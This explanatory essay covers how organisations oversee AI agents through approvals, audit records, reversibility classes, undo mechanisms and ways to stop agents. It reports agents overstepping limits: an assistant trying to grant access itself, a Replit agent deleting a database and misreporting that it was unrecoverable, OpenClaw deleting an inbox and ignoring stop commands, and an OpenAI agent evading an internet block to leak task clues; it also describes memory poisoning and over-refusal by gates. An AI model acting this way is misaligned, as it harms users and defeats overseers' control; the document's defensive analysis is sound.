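The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises public servants to include a human review or confirmation step when an agent's action would change something, by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record. The step isn't needed if the action has demonstrably low impact and people can trivially reverse it. Each agent also needs a named role accountable for it. The guide requires a plan for staffing this oversight that addresses reviewers' fatigue.

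Officials disagree about how closely people must be involved in agents' work, partly because of staffing. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, questioned at a conference on 21 October whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, and said he would not give an agent his own privileges. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be in the loop. Even under Rojas's approach, someone would still have to review the reports and monitoring results.

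### One request for access to a dashboard

The service that carries out an action needs an approval it can check, and a "yes" typed into a chat does not provide one. An approval that is not tied to a specific action can also be worse than none. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier sometimes allowed a dangerous action because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

Vivek Vuppala's Biometric Update article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* uses a small office request to describe a stricter design. Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, was testing an assistant that could file access requests when a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

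In Vuppala's example, an employee, Emily, asks the agent for view access to the Acme usage dashboard. Her sign-in proves who she is, but not what the agent may do for her. The agent finds the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what Emily may discover. If two dashboards match, it asks her to choose. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account and may request view access. The agent then shows her exactly what it will submit.

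When Emily confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This permission expires if the agent does not use it. The request system compares the submission with the record, accepts a match once and returns a tracking number. If the agent asks for a different dashboard or a higher level of access, Emily must confirm again.

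Emily has so far agreed only to let the agent request access. Someone with authority over the dashboard must still decide whether to grant it. While she waits, she tells the agent the owner is out and asks it to just give her access. The agent tries, and the application refuses because the agent's connection can check permissions but not change them. A separate provisioning service holds the credential for changing them.

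Once the designated approver agrees, the provisioning service takes the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record, not from the agent. It checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard and that Emily is still eligible. If she has moved off the Acme account since making the request, the workflow pauses for review. After the change, the agent checks what Emily can open, because a licence restriction may still block her.

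The design fails if the agent can approve its own requests. Vuppala thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants proof that the agent cannot produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey, a login key stored on the user's device. The same principle would help the airline's agent, where an approval for a refund could name the booking, the amount and the card, and the payment system could refuse everything else.

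Guaranteeing that an approval is used only once is hard, because an agent may retry a failed request in a different form. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes cases in which an agent replans, delegates or resumes after a crash and receives a new single-use token each time. Each token works only once, but an action that a human approved once still runs several times. The token issuer can prevent this by counting how often each approval has been used and keeping the count in permanent storage outside the model's prompt.

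Zhou and Zhang point out that while a message waits in a queue, the recipient's details may change or the user may withdraw her approval. The system has to check again when it sends the message, because a check made when the agent queued it would miss both changes. Zhou and Zhang also describe a design called SUDP, which ties an approval to a standardised description of the operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description.

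Vuppala's article is a practitioner's opinion, illustrated with an invented employee, and it reports no failure rates. The design is sound in theory. It can show that a person was present and agreed to one exact request, but a passkey tap is no evidence that the person read the request.

### Whether people read what they approve

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of them and later reported 97%. A high rate alone proves little about how carefully users review requests, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

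Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because every planted command was plainly dangerous. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others.

The testers and auto mode judged the same commands, so the results also suggest how much a person adds to a model judge. Anthropic reports that auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through. The testers caught six of those, or about 5%. A company that has a hurried person check the commands a classifier lets through should therefore not count on much extra protection.

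Anthropic ran this study to support its own product. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

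According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

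Users' reasons for interrupting make that reading less certain. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Most of this looks like ordinary steering, and it is hard to tell how often users stepped in because the agent was exceeding its authority.

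The same study covers 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude again did the classifying, and it had no access to any review outside the conversation.

Nearly all the evidence about attention concerns people approving their own agent's work, usually because they want it finished. Emily's approver, by contrast, did not ask for the access, is responsible for the dashboard, and may see only three requests a week. It is reasonable to expect her to read them more carefully, but Anthropic's figures do not measure this.

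### Asking fewer and better questions

Supporters of approval can accept all of this and attribute the problem to the number of requests. The simplest fix is to ask only when an agent requests more permission than the user has already granted. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval under this rule. Zhou and Zhang describe other ways to cut requests. A system called Janus applies the user's standing rules first and asks the user only about calls those rules don't settle. Prudentia gives the agent the policy while it is planning, so that it can choose steps that need fewer approvals.

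Asking only about irreversible actions would further reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible. That share comes largely from software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that emails customers all day would ask far more often, since Anthropic counts such an email as irreversible.

A second reply is to group the calls that serve one decision. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect only a preference for another way of writing the program. Even so, people seem to engage more with a plan than with each command in a long series.

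Grouping approvals suits the airline because a duty manager is unlikely to read 200 prompts carefully when an agent has to rebook 200 passengers after a storm. She could read one table of passengers, old flights and new flights, and notice that the date is wrong. Her approval should then cover exactly that table, so the agent would need a new approval to put passenger 13 on a different flight. An approval for "rebooking the affected passengers" would be easier to give, but it would let the agent decide who is affected.

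The third reply is to let routine actions run and recheck some of them afterwards. The Government of Canada recommends occasional spot checks of this kind. If reviewers examine a random share s of actions and recognise a violation with probability q when they see one, the chance that they find at least one of k violations is

1 − (1 − sq)^k.

Suppose the airline rechecks 5% of refunds and its reviewers recognise half of the bad ones they check. A single bad refund then has a 2.5% chance of discovery. If the agent makes the same mistake 50 times, the chance that reviewers notice at least once rises to about 72%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a rule the agent has misunderstood, but it will usually miss a single theft. Because reviewers see the refund only after the money has left, sampling cannot replace approval for a payment that nobody can recover.

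An organisation could also use the method of Anthropic's experiment to measure whether its approvers are paying attention. It would occasionally insert a harmless fake request that should obviously be rejected, and count how many people approve it. This would take little effort and show whether an approval step works before a real case depends on it.

### What a record needs to contain

The organisation also needs a record of each action so that people can find out who decided on it. Vuppala warns that if an agent uses an administrator's account to help Emily, no one can tell from the log who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it.

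A useful record of Emily's request would contain at least the following.

| Field | In Emily's case |
|---|---|
| Both identities | Emily's account, and the assistant acting for her |
| Operation and object | One request for view access, with the dashboard's identifier |
| Rule version | The access policy as it stood when the check ran |
| Evidence | What Emily saw when she confirmed, and her assignment to Acme |
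| Decision | Who approved or refused, when, and the reason for any refusal |
| Outcome | What Emily could open afterwards |

Teams can easily forget to record the rule version. If a company tightens its policy in March, an investigator in April needs to know that a February decision was correct under February's rules. Shah and Kathrotia would store a hash of the rule files the agent loaded. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the files, and it changes if they change. They would also record whether ordinary code or a model made each check, because a model may not give the same answer again.

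Privacy limits how much a record can hold. The Government of Canada advises logging the tool, the time, the outcome and the type of each argument, but logging the actual values only when oversight, security or the programme's integrity requires them. A log that follows the minimum would show that an agent sent an email but not the address it went to, so it would not help a citizen whose file went to the wrong person. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in a separate, restricted store and putting only its hash in the log. An investigator with permission can then retrieve the text and confirm that nobody has altered it.

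The agent must not be able to write to the record. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could delete the evidence, and even an uncompromised one may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have each entry written by the harness, the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls and assembles its prompts.

To make tampering visible, the harness chains the entries together. If r(i) is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the entry's fingerprint is

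h(i) = H(r(i), h(i−1)).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If someone changes entry 12, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 13, and an auditor can find the break. The chain does not protect against an administrator who controls the whole store and recomputes every later fingerprint, a case Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their guarantees. They describe another system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish fingerprints on a public ledger, where the administrator could not replace them unnoticed.

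An attacker can also try to corrupt a record from outside. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers planted a single line of false provenance in a tool's output, and a simple check then missed most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The harness can avoid this by recording which call produced each piece of text, rather than relying on any origin stated in the text itself.

### Agents that run for days

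A log of tool calls may be enough for an agent that answers one customer, but in a long task, much of what goes wrong happens between the calls. When the conversation gets too long for the model to read, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summarisers kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. If a manager tells an agent on Monday not to contact a certain customer, that instruction may be missing from the summary by Wednesday. If the agent then emails the customer, the tool log will show the email but not the manager's instruction.

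An agent's long-term memory can lose the source of a claim. The agent might read in a stranger's email that refunds above $500 no longer need approval and save this as a note. If the system later merges its notes and drops the origin, the note looks like company policy. Shah and Kathrotia report that notes gained authority in this way in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

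They therefore record every point where information moves, including summaries, memory writes, handovers to other agents and returns to an earlier state. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included a lost constraint and an approval that ran again after a rollback.

| Record kept | Faulty runs detected | Faulty step correctly identified |
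|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Every transfer, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Every transfer, with some model checks | 98.3% | 98.3% |

None of the three wrongly flagged a fault-free run. The gap is large, but Shah and Kathrotia planted faults that their own records were designed to expose, and real failures will be harder to detect. The result still shows that a log of tool calls leaves out the information needed to explain some failures. The extra records are small, averaging 524 bytes each, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte, not counting the full text in the separate store.

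Existing logs often contain much less information. Researchers replayed published agent runs through an automatic monitor, but the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without this information, the monitor could not distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Someone has to read it

Records are useful only if someone examines them, and examining them is difficult. Shah and Kathrotia report that, on a collection of failure logs from groups of agents, the best of three early automatic methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Human reviewers who know the business have an advantage over software, but they may have time to open only one entry in thousands. An organisation that replaces approvals with records, as Rojas would in part, needs to budget for reviewing them. Otherwise, the lack of attention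 that weakens approvals will also weaken the review of records.

The Government of Canada's guide tries to ensure that someone reads each agent's records. A named role must be responsible for monitoring the agent, with a delegate for absences. When the person in that role leaves, the department must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over. The guide also recommends that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. This tests the agent and keeps reviewers in practice, since an employee who has not processed a refund for two years may no longer recognise a bad one.

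## The case for stopping agents and undoing what they did

Every check described so far lets some bad actions through, whether code, a model or a person applies it. Supporters of the fifth view expect this, so they want people to be able to stop an agent quickly and reverse most of what it did. They would give agents more freedom wherever that is possible.

Nobody has to foresee an agent's mistake to undo it. An airline can reverse a bad rebooking as long as it notices that a passenger is on the wrong flight, whereas preventing one takes a rule, a judge or an approver that recognises the mistake beforehand. The same undo works whether the agent misread a booking, followed a hidden instruction or chose a bad action without being told to. Undo could also save reviewers' attention, since an agent tidying a folder could work without approval prompts if copies of the files were saved.

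How much freedom this justifies depends on how many actions people can really undo, and on how fast they can stop the rest.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what people could recover after a call does what was requested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
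| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave a small trace | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
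| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Sending a document to someone outside the company | Never act alone |

R1 has three conditions. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must already have the right to restore it, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. An audit log with a booking's old details meets the first condition, but if the agent needs a supervisor to restore the booking, the change belongs in R3.

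A tool's class can depend on its arguments. A database tool that can both read and delete gets the class of its broadest effect, unless a rule identifies a form of the call as harmless. Such rules have to be narrow, because a query that starts with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. Any tool the system does not recognise counts as R4.

A company can lower the class of some calls, but not disclosures, by saving the current state before they run. The system must confirm the saved copy first, and if the save fails, the call keeps its original class.

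A gate is an enforcement point that looks up the class of each call before the call runs. Waghmare and Sufi's released version refers R2 to R4 calls to a person and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent software's existing rules. Once an agent has read data in a session, the gate treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 62% in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled only 31 restorable and 115 irreversible. AI helped draft these labels. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable,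 but he put just two tools in that class. Waghmare and Sufi had made partly different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, so the exact counts mean little, but fully restorable tools seem to be scarce in both sets of labels.

That scarcity shows up when the gate is applied to recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. Classifying actions therefore saved no approvals. Saving copies of files beforehand removed one request. The gate flagged all 29 attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could tie to a particular action, while the simple rule flagged 18. The gate caught the extra 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data. To give agents more freedom, a company has to change its tools so that more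 of their effects are restorable, because classifying actions isn't enough by itself.

### An undo can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent makes a mistake while editing one paragraph of a shared document at 10:00, and a colleague improves another paragraph at 10:30. If someone notices the mistake at 11:00 and restores the copy saved before the agent started, they erase the colleague's improvement along with the agent's edit.

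Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four versions of a file, using three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restores the saved copy regardless of any later changes. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the edit. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones. The results were the same for all four versions.

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
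|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

They also found that undoing an agent's work can remove the wrong change in Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code. Each recorded change is called a commit, and the usual undo steps back by one commit. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the undo dropped the colleague's commit from the current history and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

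In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but it also erased the other person's row. A test that compared only the database before the agent acted and after the deletion would count this as a perfect recovery, so the test also has to check that other people's later work is still there.

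A safer undo first checks that the value is still what the agent set it to. If an agent changed a price from $90 to $19, for example, the system sets it back to $90 only if it is still $19. In the database tests, this kind of undo restored the old value when someone had since edited a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed that row.

Even a simple action can be recoverable on one computer and not on another. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three. These were small tests on cases chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use. None of them involved two people writing at the same time, which would probably make recovery harder.

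### Checkpoints and inverse operations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that people can return to. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion.

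However, the agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Purvis said the agent had hallucinated this, and that Replit then made it search the company's documentation before answering. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand or overwritten data that was still recoverable. It would be safer for the platform to show users what it can restore without relying on the model that made the mistake.

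Restoring the agent's own state carries a different risk, because the agent forgets what it did after the checkpoint. If the system restores the airline's agent to a point before it paid a refund, the agent may pay the refund again. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what a restored agent may retry.

An inverse operation exactly reverses a single action, as when an agent deletes a file it just created. This disturbs less than restoring a checkpoint, but someone has to know the right inverse and which values to put back. Avinash Rajeev, who leads a technology risk platform at the consultancy PwC, told IT Brew that he would let agents plan and coordinate but leave critical changes to ordinary scripts. A script can write an "undo file" that holds the original state or the exact reverse step.

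### Sagas

Many business actions have no exact inverse. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long job divided into steps T(1), T(2) and so on, each paired with a compensating action C(1), C(2) and so on. If step k + 1 fails, the system runs

C(k), C(k − 1), …, C(1).

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no hire car is available. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller is not left with a half-finished trip, though she may have paid a cancellation fee.

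*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of AI agents, pairing every operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while it sets up the workflow. The undo plan can therefore contain a model's mistakes too, and a company may not find them until it needs the plan.

They also describe STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, whose agents repair faults in cloud computing systems. STRATUS groups repair steps into limited batches and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a list of completed actions, and STRATUS keeps or reverses a batch based on a score for the severity of the fault. This suits a data centre, where failures are already measured, but an airline has no single score for judging whether 200 rebookings made things better or worse.

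The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares the STRATUS safeguard to a rollback mechanism. It found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study of agent applications in production.

### Refusing actions that have no undo

POLAR has a person record, for each tool that changes something, whether its effect can be reversed exactly, can be compensated for by a later action, or is permanent. Before an agent's call runs, ordinary code uses these records and the current state of the system to search for a sequence of steps that would reverse it.

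Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. Let w be the author's confidence in the entry and l the share lost in compensation. An exact inverse scores w, a compensating action scores w × (1 − l), and a permanent effect scores 0. A sequence's score is its lowest step score, and POLAR refuses any sequence that scores below 0.80. When w is 1, POLAR allows a cancellation that loses 10% (a score of 0.90) but refuses one that loses 30% (a score of 0.70).

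Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models, most of them small, on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They also tested a simplified gate based on SagaLLM's list of compensating actions. The scores below are average task rewards, where 1 means the agent completed every task.

| Model and tasks | No gate | SagaLLM-style gate | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.291 | 0.403 | 0.473 |
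| Qwen3 8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.440 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.211 | 0.213 |

POLAR raised the score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task set, and the SagaLLM-style gate did so in 7. Both tended to help weak models with airline tasks and to hurt stronger models. In retail, the calls POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers were entitled to request.

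Even the airline gains may come mostly from refusing more often and have little to do with reversibility. Kang, Cho and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. Their airline records contain none, so it refused nearly every change. Qwen3 8B's score rose by 0.087 with that version and by 0.080 with the full one.

### What no later action can repair

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) states the general limit: "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The paper studies users who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent has researched venues, paid a deposit on a hall in Lyon and started on the programme when the user moves the event to Paris. Keeping the research does no harm, but cancelling the deposit costs money, and no planner or better model can avoid that cost once the agent has paid.

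The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and has no exact inverse. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for what came after and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with the DeepSeek-V3 model and simulated tools, its results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of starting again, but starting again discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

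The proof of the limit follows almost directly from the definitions, but the limit is useful in practice because it shows that effort should go into the tools and the order of the steps. A company can add a cancellation function to a service that lacks one, or have the agent leave irreversible steps until last. If a mail tool held each message for ten minutes, someone who noticed a bad email in that time could stop it.

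Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring a task by the share of its tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The measure is easy to compute but does not reflect how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with 11 tools of this kind and one for sending email would score 0.92, even if most of its actions are emails to customers.

Researchers disagree on how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call any intended disclosure to outsiders irreversible. The right classification probably depends on the email. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time. But if the airline's agent sends a stranger a list of passport numbers, a second email asking him to delete it can't make him forget the numbers or destroy his copies. The airline could replace a leaked password, making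 the old one useless, but it can't change its passengers' dates of birth.

Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. For such actions, supporters of recovery generally rely on human approval beforehand instead.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Stopping an agent can mean several things when, for example, a duty manager discovers at the twelfth passenger that the agent is rebooking people for the wrong day.

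| What she does | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the model | New decisions by that model | Calls already running, and scripts or other agents it has started |
| Refuses new calls at the enforcement point | New actions that pass through that point | Requests that services have already accepted, and actions by any other route |
| Revokes the agent's credentials | New requests to services that check them | Requests already submitted, and use of data the agent has copied |
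| Cancels submitted requests | Changes the reservation system has not yet made | Changes it has already made |

She may need all four. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has got. Revoking access blocks future database reads, but information the agent has already stored needs separate controls. Cancelling a submitted request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out, and not every service allows this.

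An abrupt stop can also do damage. If the agent has cancelled passenger twelve's old seat but not yet booked the new one, revoking its credentials leaves her with no flight, and the agent can no longer repair the booking. The manager would do better to block new rebookings first, let the current one finish or reverse its completed steps, and then revoke access. The undo should run under a different identity, because the agent's own may no longer work.

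The manager also has options short of stopping the agent completely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or denying an action: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the call, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling back an effect. She could limit the agent to reading, so it could still list the passengers it moved. In tests of the core software, each decision took less than ten microseconds, but Tallam has not yet evaluated the full design with live agents.

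### A purchase that times out

Revoking an agent's access is different from cancelling a request it has already sent. For example, a user allows an agent to buy one laptop. The agent sends the order at 14:00, and by 14:01 the shop has not replied. The order may never have arrived, the shop may have sold the laptop but its reply got lost, or the shop may still be processing the payment. The agent can't tell which of these happened, because it has received no reply in any of them.

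If the user revokes the grant at 14:02, the agent cannot try again, but she still doesn't know whether she has bought a laptop. Zhou and Zhang say the system has to ask the shop about the original request or obtain a record that confirms what happened. Until then, it should keep the request on file with its unknown outcome and the version of the grant that authorised it, and treat the laptop as possibly bought.

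If she leaves the grant in place, the agent can retry safely as long as it reuses the identifier from its first attempt. If both requests carry the label "order-7", a shop that keeps a record of these labels will recognise the repeat and sell only one laptop. But a shop that prevents duplicates may not report outcomes, so the user could still be unsure whether the first order went through.

This protection works only if the second attempt is the same request. An agent that replans may take the timeout as a sign that the shop is unreliable and order from a competitor. The new order gets a new identifier, and each shop sees one legitimate purchase.

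One remedy would be to attach the identifier to the user's decision to buy a laptop, and to keep it in ordinary code outside the model. That code would refuse any further laptop order, from any shop, while the outcome of the first was unknown. This does the same job as the reservation record for limits that several agents share. It works for "buy one laptop" because the instruction sets a number that software can enforce. It would be much harder for "keep the office supplied", where a second order might be a duplicate or the next one the office needs.

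If two laptops arrive, the user can return one. Sagas routinely handle this kind of reversal, but she still has to pay for both and wait for the refund, and some sellers do not accept returns.

### An inbox and a fleet

Some agents are hard to stop. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted about OpenClaw, an agent she had connected to her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in the post, which PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reproduces. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

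IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue's message telling the agent that it had not stopped until she killed every process on the machine. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. The entry reports that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while Yue said it deleted them.

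Her commands to stop went to the same model that had already lost her first instruction. A stop control needs to act on the ordinary code around the model, and the user has to be able to reach it from anywhere. If her mail provider had let her withdraw the agent's access from her phone, that would also have prevented further deletions.

A developer may need to stop many agents at once. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's report, describes how an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access on 20 September 2026. The agent found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After a successful test, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from its task.

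OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. Earlier, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code.

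The September run was slow to stop, however. OpenAI had expected it to halt automatically, but it did not, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, or they had to pause the run at once. If that procedure covered the September run, the stop came at least two hours late.

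Stopping the run could not recall the 18 questions either. The task was built around a public blog post, so this disclosure probably did little harm, but customer records sent the same way would have been just as impossible to recall.

Suspending every agent also halts those that are working properly. OpenAI could accept lost research time, but an airline that suspended all its agents during a storm would strand passengers unless it still had enough staff who knew how to rebook them.

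### Carelessness and harm that remains

Critics worry that being able to undo an agent's actions makes people careless. A manager who believes her team can restore anything may grant wider access, drop approvals and look at the records less often. This seems plausible, though none of the experiments on recovery measured it. Anthropic's usage figures give mixed evidence, since experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

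Supporters can answer by making an agent's freedom depend on tested recovery. Waghmare and Sufi write that "there is an undo command" is not enough to justify autonomy. They want evidence of a saved state, the authority to restore it, a recovery path that works and protection for later edits. An airline could practise by having an agent make wrong changes to test bookings, then timing how long staff take to notice and repair them.

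The pre-approved budget for R2 actions would also help by capping losses and making the cost of carelessness visible. Suppose the airline lets its agent cause up to $1,000 a day in compensation costs. If the agent uses that up by ten in the morning, it has to ask before making any further change until someone finds out why.

The ceiling matters because agents work fast. An agent that changes 60 bookings an hour can get 150 wrong in two and a half hours, which is how long OpenAI's run continued after a person acknowledged the alert. Undoing 150 changes one at a time takes far longer than making them, and some of the flights will have left by then.

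The objection that compensation does not erase harm is harder to answer. Waghmare and Sufi accept that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so they keep reversibility separate from severity. A passenger whose booking the agent wrongly cancels may miss a funeral, and a travel certificate does not change that. Their definition of R2 also lets the wrong party decide here. An action counts as compensable if the result is acceptable to the party responsible for it, which is the airline, so the passenger has no say in whether a certificate is enough.

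## Whether business rules can be translated into machine checks

Fixed rules, approval thresholds and compensation budgets must all be translated from written policy into machine checks. How hard a rule is to translate depends mostly on what information the software needs to apply it. Researchers often study this with the simulated airline and shop from τ-bench. Its two successors are τ²-bench, which adds a phone company, and τ³-bench, which revises many of the tasks.

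| Kind of rule | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | At most five passengers on a reservation | The arguments of the call |
| Precondition | The payment card must be in the customer's profile | The current state of a record |
| Order of steps | Identify the customer before opening her order | A log of what has happened so far |
| Running total | No more than $1,000 a day in compensation | A count that covers every agent able to add to it |
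| Duty to act | Notify the customer within 24 hours | A clock, and something that can send the notice |
| Judgement | Rank suppliers fairly | Someone's interpretation of "fairly" |

A single sentence of policy can mix several kinds of condition. One airline's policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if travel insurance covers the customer's reason. Software can look up the booking time, flight status and cabin, but deciding whether insurance covers "my sister moved her wedding" takes judgement.

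Machine checks can enforce limits on running totals when one component sees every contribution. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a FORGE rule that adds up the code edits that no passing security scan has covered and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000 lines.

### What a check that only blocks can enforce

An enforcement point knows what an agent has done and what it is trying to do now, but not what it will do later. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor with that knowledge can enforce if all it can do is stop the program. He treated a run as a sequence of steps. If P is the set of runs a policy accepts, the monitor can enforce P only if every unacceptable run has a finite opening part σ such that

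στ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

Each violation must become definite at a specific step, and no later step can correct it. Computer scientists call this kind of policy a safety property.

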